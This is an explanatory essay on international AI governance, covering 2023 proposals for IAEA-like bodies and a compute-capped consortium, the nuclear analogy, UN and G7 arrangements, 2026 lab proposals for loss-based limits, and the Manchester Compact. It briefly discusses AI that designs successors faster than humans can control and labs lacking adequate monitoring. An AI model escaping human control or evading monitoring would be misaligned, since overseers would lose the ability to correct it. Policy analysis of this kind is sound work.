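Australia had to rely on OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach because no international body could inspect the company's records. In 2023 several groups proposed bodies that might have had that power, ranging from a panel of scientists to a world laboratory with a monopoly on the most advanced research. Governments have since set up panels, summits and a reporting scheme, but no worldwide body can yet inspect a developer or order it to stop.

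### Four models from July 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted proposals by what an institution would do. Its 11 contributors, who included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four models and had doubts about all of them.

**Scientific consensus.** A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, but there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to summarise. Governments might also influence the findings to suit themselves. Inviting more countries would give the commission more authority but make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues thought a smaller, less official panel might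 keep up with the technology better.

**Standards and monitoring.** An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they had. In the mildest form of checking, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The international bodies for civil aviation and money laundering go further and examine each country's rules, much as in the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. The strictest form, sending inspectors into data centres, would be the hardest to get countries to accept. International standards also take years to write, by which time a frontier model is outdated and widely available. A small group of like-minded countries could move faster, but might struggle to bring in the others.

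**Access.** A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced models for countries that cannot afford their own. Precedents include Gavi, which does something similar with vaccines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. The Collaborative could also reward countries for accepting safety rules. But a model is of little use where people lack electricity, training or local businesses to apply it. Models powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be dangerous. The Collaborative could reduce that danger by running the models itself and keeping the weights, though its members would then depend on it.

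**Safety research.** An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers a shared laboratory, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Its staff would need access to the best models, which companies guard closely, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed. Ho and colleagues suggested joint appointments and pointed out that researchers can do some of this work through ordinary customer access or on older models.

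### An inspectorate or a single laboratory

On 22 May 2023, six days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony, OpenAI co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Under their proposal, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for any project above a certain level of capability or compute. They also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year, an idea that OpenAI took up again in 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in June 2023 that he favoured an agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

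*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first published by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in October 2023, went much further. It proposed a Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC. Only MAGIC would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies below that cap but above a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that their work was safe, and everyone else could carry on as before. Governments would also build a "kill switch" for emergencies and practise using it, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes.

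Under the plan, a developer must prove that a model is safe before continuing, whereas company safety policies let it continue unless tests find a danger. Miotti compared this to nuclear regulation in the United States, where a plant may add no more than 0.1% to the cancer risk of people living nearby. But nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for an AI model, and according to the paper, experts do not know how to prove a model safe, so the danger threshold might have worked as a second ban in practice.

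The cap was about one-twentieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so it would have prohibited models of a size already on sale. It would also have been hard to enforce. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, reaches the cap of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and far more companies can afford 1,000 chips than 100,000. MAGIC was meant to update the cap as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability has halved every eight months since October 2023, the cap would now have to be about 4 × 10²² to hold models to the same abilities. A single server with eight chips can reach that in five months, so inspectors would have many more computers to find each time the cap was lowered.

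Miotti wanted most major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley summit, but none did. The paper also graded possible results of the summit in advance, and rated a result "adequate" if governments agreed in principle to limit the scaling of AI. The Bletchley Declaration did not meet that standard, because it acknowledged the possibility of catastrophic harm but did not include such an agreement.

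### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| | Nuclear technology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and plutonium | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Who holds the technology | Mostly governments and companies they closely control | Private companies in a few countries, and anyone who has downloaded open weights |
| What states gain by joining | Help with nuclear power, and some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs | Possibly chips, access to models and early warning of dangers |

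The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras to check that none has gone missing. This kind of accounting can show that someone has stolen a kilogram of plutonium, but not that someone has copied an AI model's weights, because copying leaves the original in place.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than institutions do. Governments also disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the atomic bomb's destructive power was clear after 1945. The IAEA has had trouble with enforcement too. It reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993, but the country still tested a nuclear bomb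 in 2006.

Defenders of the comparison reply that inspectors should count chips, not software. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in the review, studied the successes and failures of nuclear arms control and concluded that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as those already solved by arms inspectors, if governments focused on hardware and prepared the methods early. Belfield adds that frontier training requires such large, expensive data centres that regulators could focus on five to ten companies. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour governing AI through chips, but Hatz reports that they accept limits to the approach, since chips emit no detectable radiation and the release of a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

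An inspectorate could plausibly confirm that nobody was training a model above an agreed size, so the defenders have the stronger argument about training. But it could do nothing about a model whose weights were already public, and the critics are more persuasive about everything that happens after training.

A more serious problem with the IAEA as a model is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five powers that the treaty recognises as having them, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with those two countries, because most frontier developers are there. The 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their medium-range missiles is a closer precedent, because each side let the other's inspectors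 into its missile sites. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the agreement.

Rivals may also distrust a plan because of who proposes it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that rivals will not see a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could make the same complaint about any plan that rewards members with American-designed chips, including Belfield's.

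Belfield proposes building up to an international agency gradually. National institutes would test models, form a network and develop common safeguards at the AI summits. An international agency would then monitor whether countries complied, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The institutes and their network exist, but governments have not reached the later stages.

### What governments built

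| Arrangement | What it does | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI | No |
| OECD reporting scheme, February 2025 | Publishes developers' answers about the code | No |
| UN advisory body, October 2023 | Advised the secretary-general until September 2024 | No |
| UN scientific panel, August 2025 | Summarises research every year | No |
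| UN Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Brings governments and others together to talk | No |
| Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, 2024–2026 | Produce declarations and company pledges | No |
| International AI Safety Report, from 2024 | Summarises research on the risks of general-purpose AI | No |

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima process at its summit in that city in May 2023. On 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for developers. Much of the code resembles the White House commitments from July, including its provisions on red-teaming, security, public reports and watermarks. The code also includes managing risks throughout a model's life and protecting personal data and intellectual property, which the White House text barely mentioned.

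In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a scheme in which developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers. Outsiders can now compare what two companies say about the same promise, which is close to what Wang and colleagues recommended for voluntary commitments. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, and companies can choose not to take part.

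Guterres announced a 39-member UN advisory body on 26 October 2023. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. It did not recommend an international agency for the time being, but said the world might need one with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, and scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

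The UN panel closely resembles the commission that Ho and colleagues described. Its 40 members serve as individuals, no more than two may share a nationality or employer, and its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like the IPCC's. These rules give the panel some protection from political pressure, but its creation was still political. The General Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, with 117 countries in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

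The International AI Safety Report is faster and less official than the IPCC's reports. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries nominate advisers, but the chair and the writers decide what it says. Unlike with the IPCC's summaries, no government can veto a sentence, but a government can also ignore the findings without contradicting anything it approved. The United States backed the first full edition but not the second.

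The summits after Bletchley moved away from safety. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten governments and the EU agreed to connect their testing institutes. This network first met in San Francisco that November, without China. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that dealt mainly with economic benefits and access, which made it easier for so many of them to accept.

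The one binding international agreement from this period is a convention on AI that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires the countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. It sets no limits on frontier models and does not cover national security.

Governments have thus made the most progress on scientific consensus, which requires the least of them, and much less on the other models. A partnership called Current AI, launched in Paris with $400 million for AI in the public interest, is a small step towards the Collaborative. Britain's AI Security Institute started an international fund for alignment research in 2025 with £15 million, but this falls far short of an institution like CERN.

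### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff of the leading laboratories signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The signatories' main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

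No chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic signed the pause letter of March 2023, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the new letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

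That title refers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Each company therefore wants proof that its rivals have slowed down too. The US government can already impose delays on American companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. The signatories lacked a way to slow down all developers at once, including those in China.

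By September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 22 November he proposed shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would not pass a limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard.

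Perplexity comes from a number called the loss. For each word or piece of a word in a test text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Averaging this over the whole text gives the model's loss, and

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private test code at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics.

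A limit based on a model's loss still applies if a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with less compute, whereas that model could fall below a compute threshold. But outsiders can check compute more easily than loss, because only the developer can run a test on its own secret code.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman supported shared limits. They revealed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position. According to The Rupture Brief, their essay named no outside body to verify the limits. In 2023, they had wanted an international authority with powers of inspection.

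Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone. Each company tests on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. A limit on loss would treat the two models the same, giving developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path.

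Kaplan is right that loss cannot be the only measure. A neutral body could make loss figures comparable by testing every company's models on the same secret text, but it would still need to test the finished models. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and track how much of its AI research is done by AI.

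Neither company has bound itself to a limit, and the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett identified in 2023 applies to any agreement between them. A limit that only American companies observed might also gain very little time, because Chinese developers are some months behind. Companies therefore have good reasons to want governments involved.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants governments to take this up during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. When he announced the plan in September 2026, he presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the Manchester Compact:

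- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those without their own testers.

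The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China, the EU and the African Union. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the British effort needs the support of both the United States and China. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or permanent staff, so anything it agrees will bind a developer only if countries write it into their own laws. This has worked in banking, where G20 leaders endorsed tougher capital rules in 2010 and most members then adopted versions of them. However, finance ministries already had experienced bank regulators to write and enforce the details.

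A compact that only declared that humans must stay in control would add little, because the leading developers already agreed to that in the Dumfries House Principles. The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could change more if the standards set deadlines and rights of access. Under a common 72-hour deadline, as in New York's RAISE Act, Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach by mid-August instead of 10 September.
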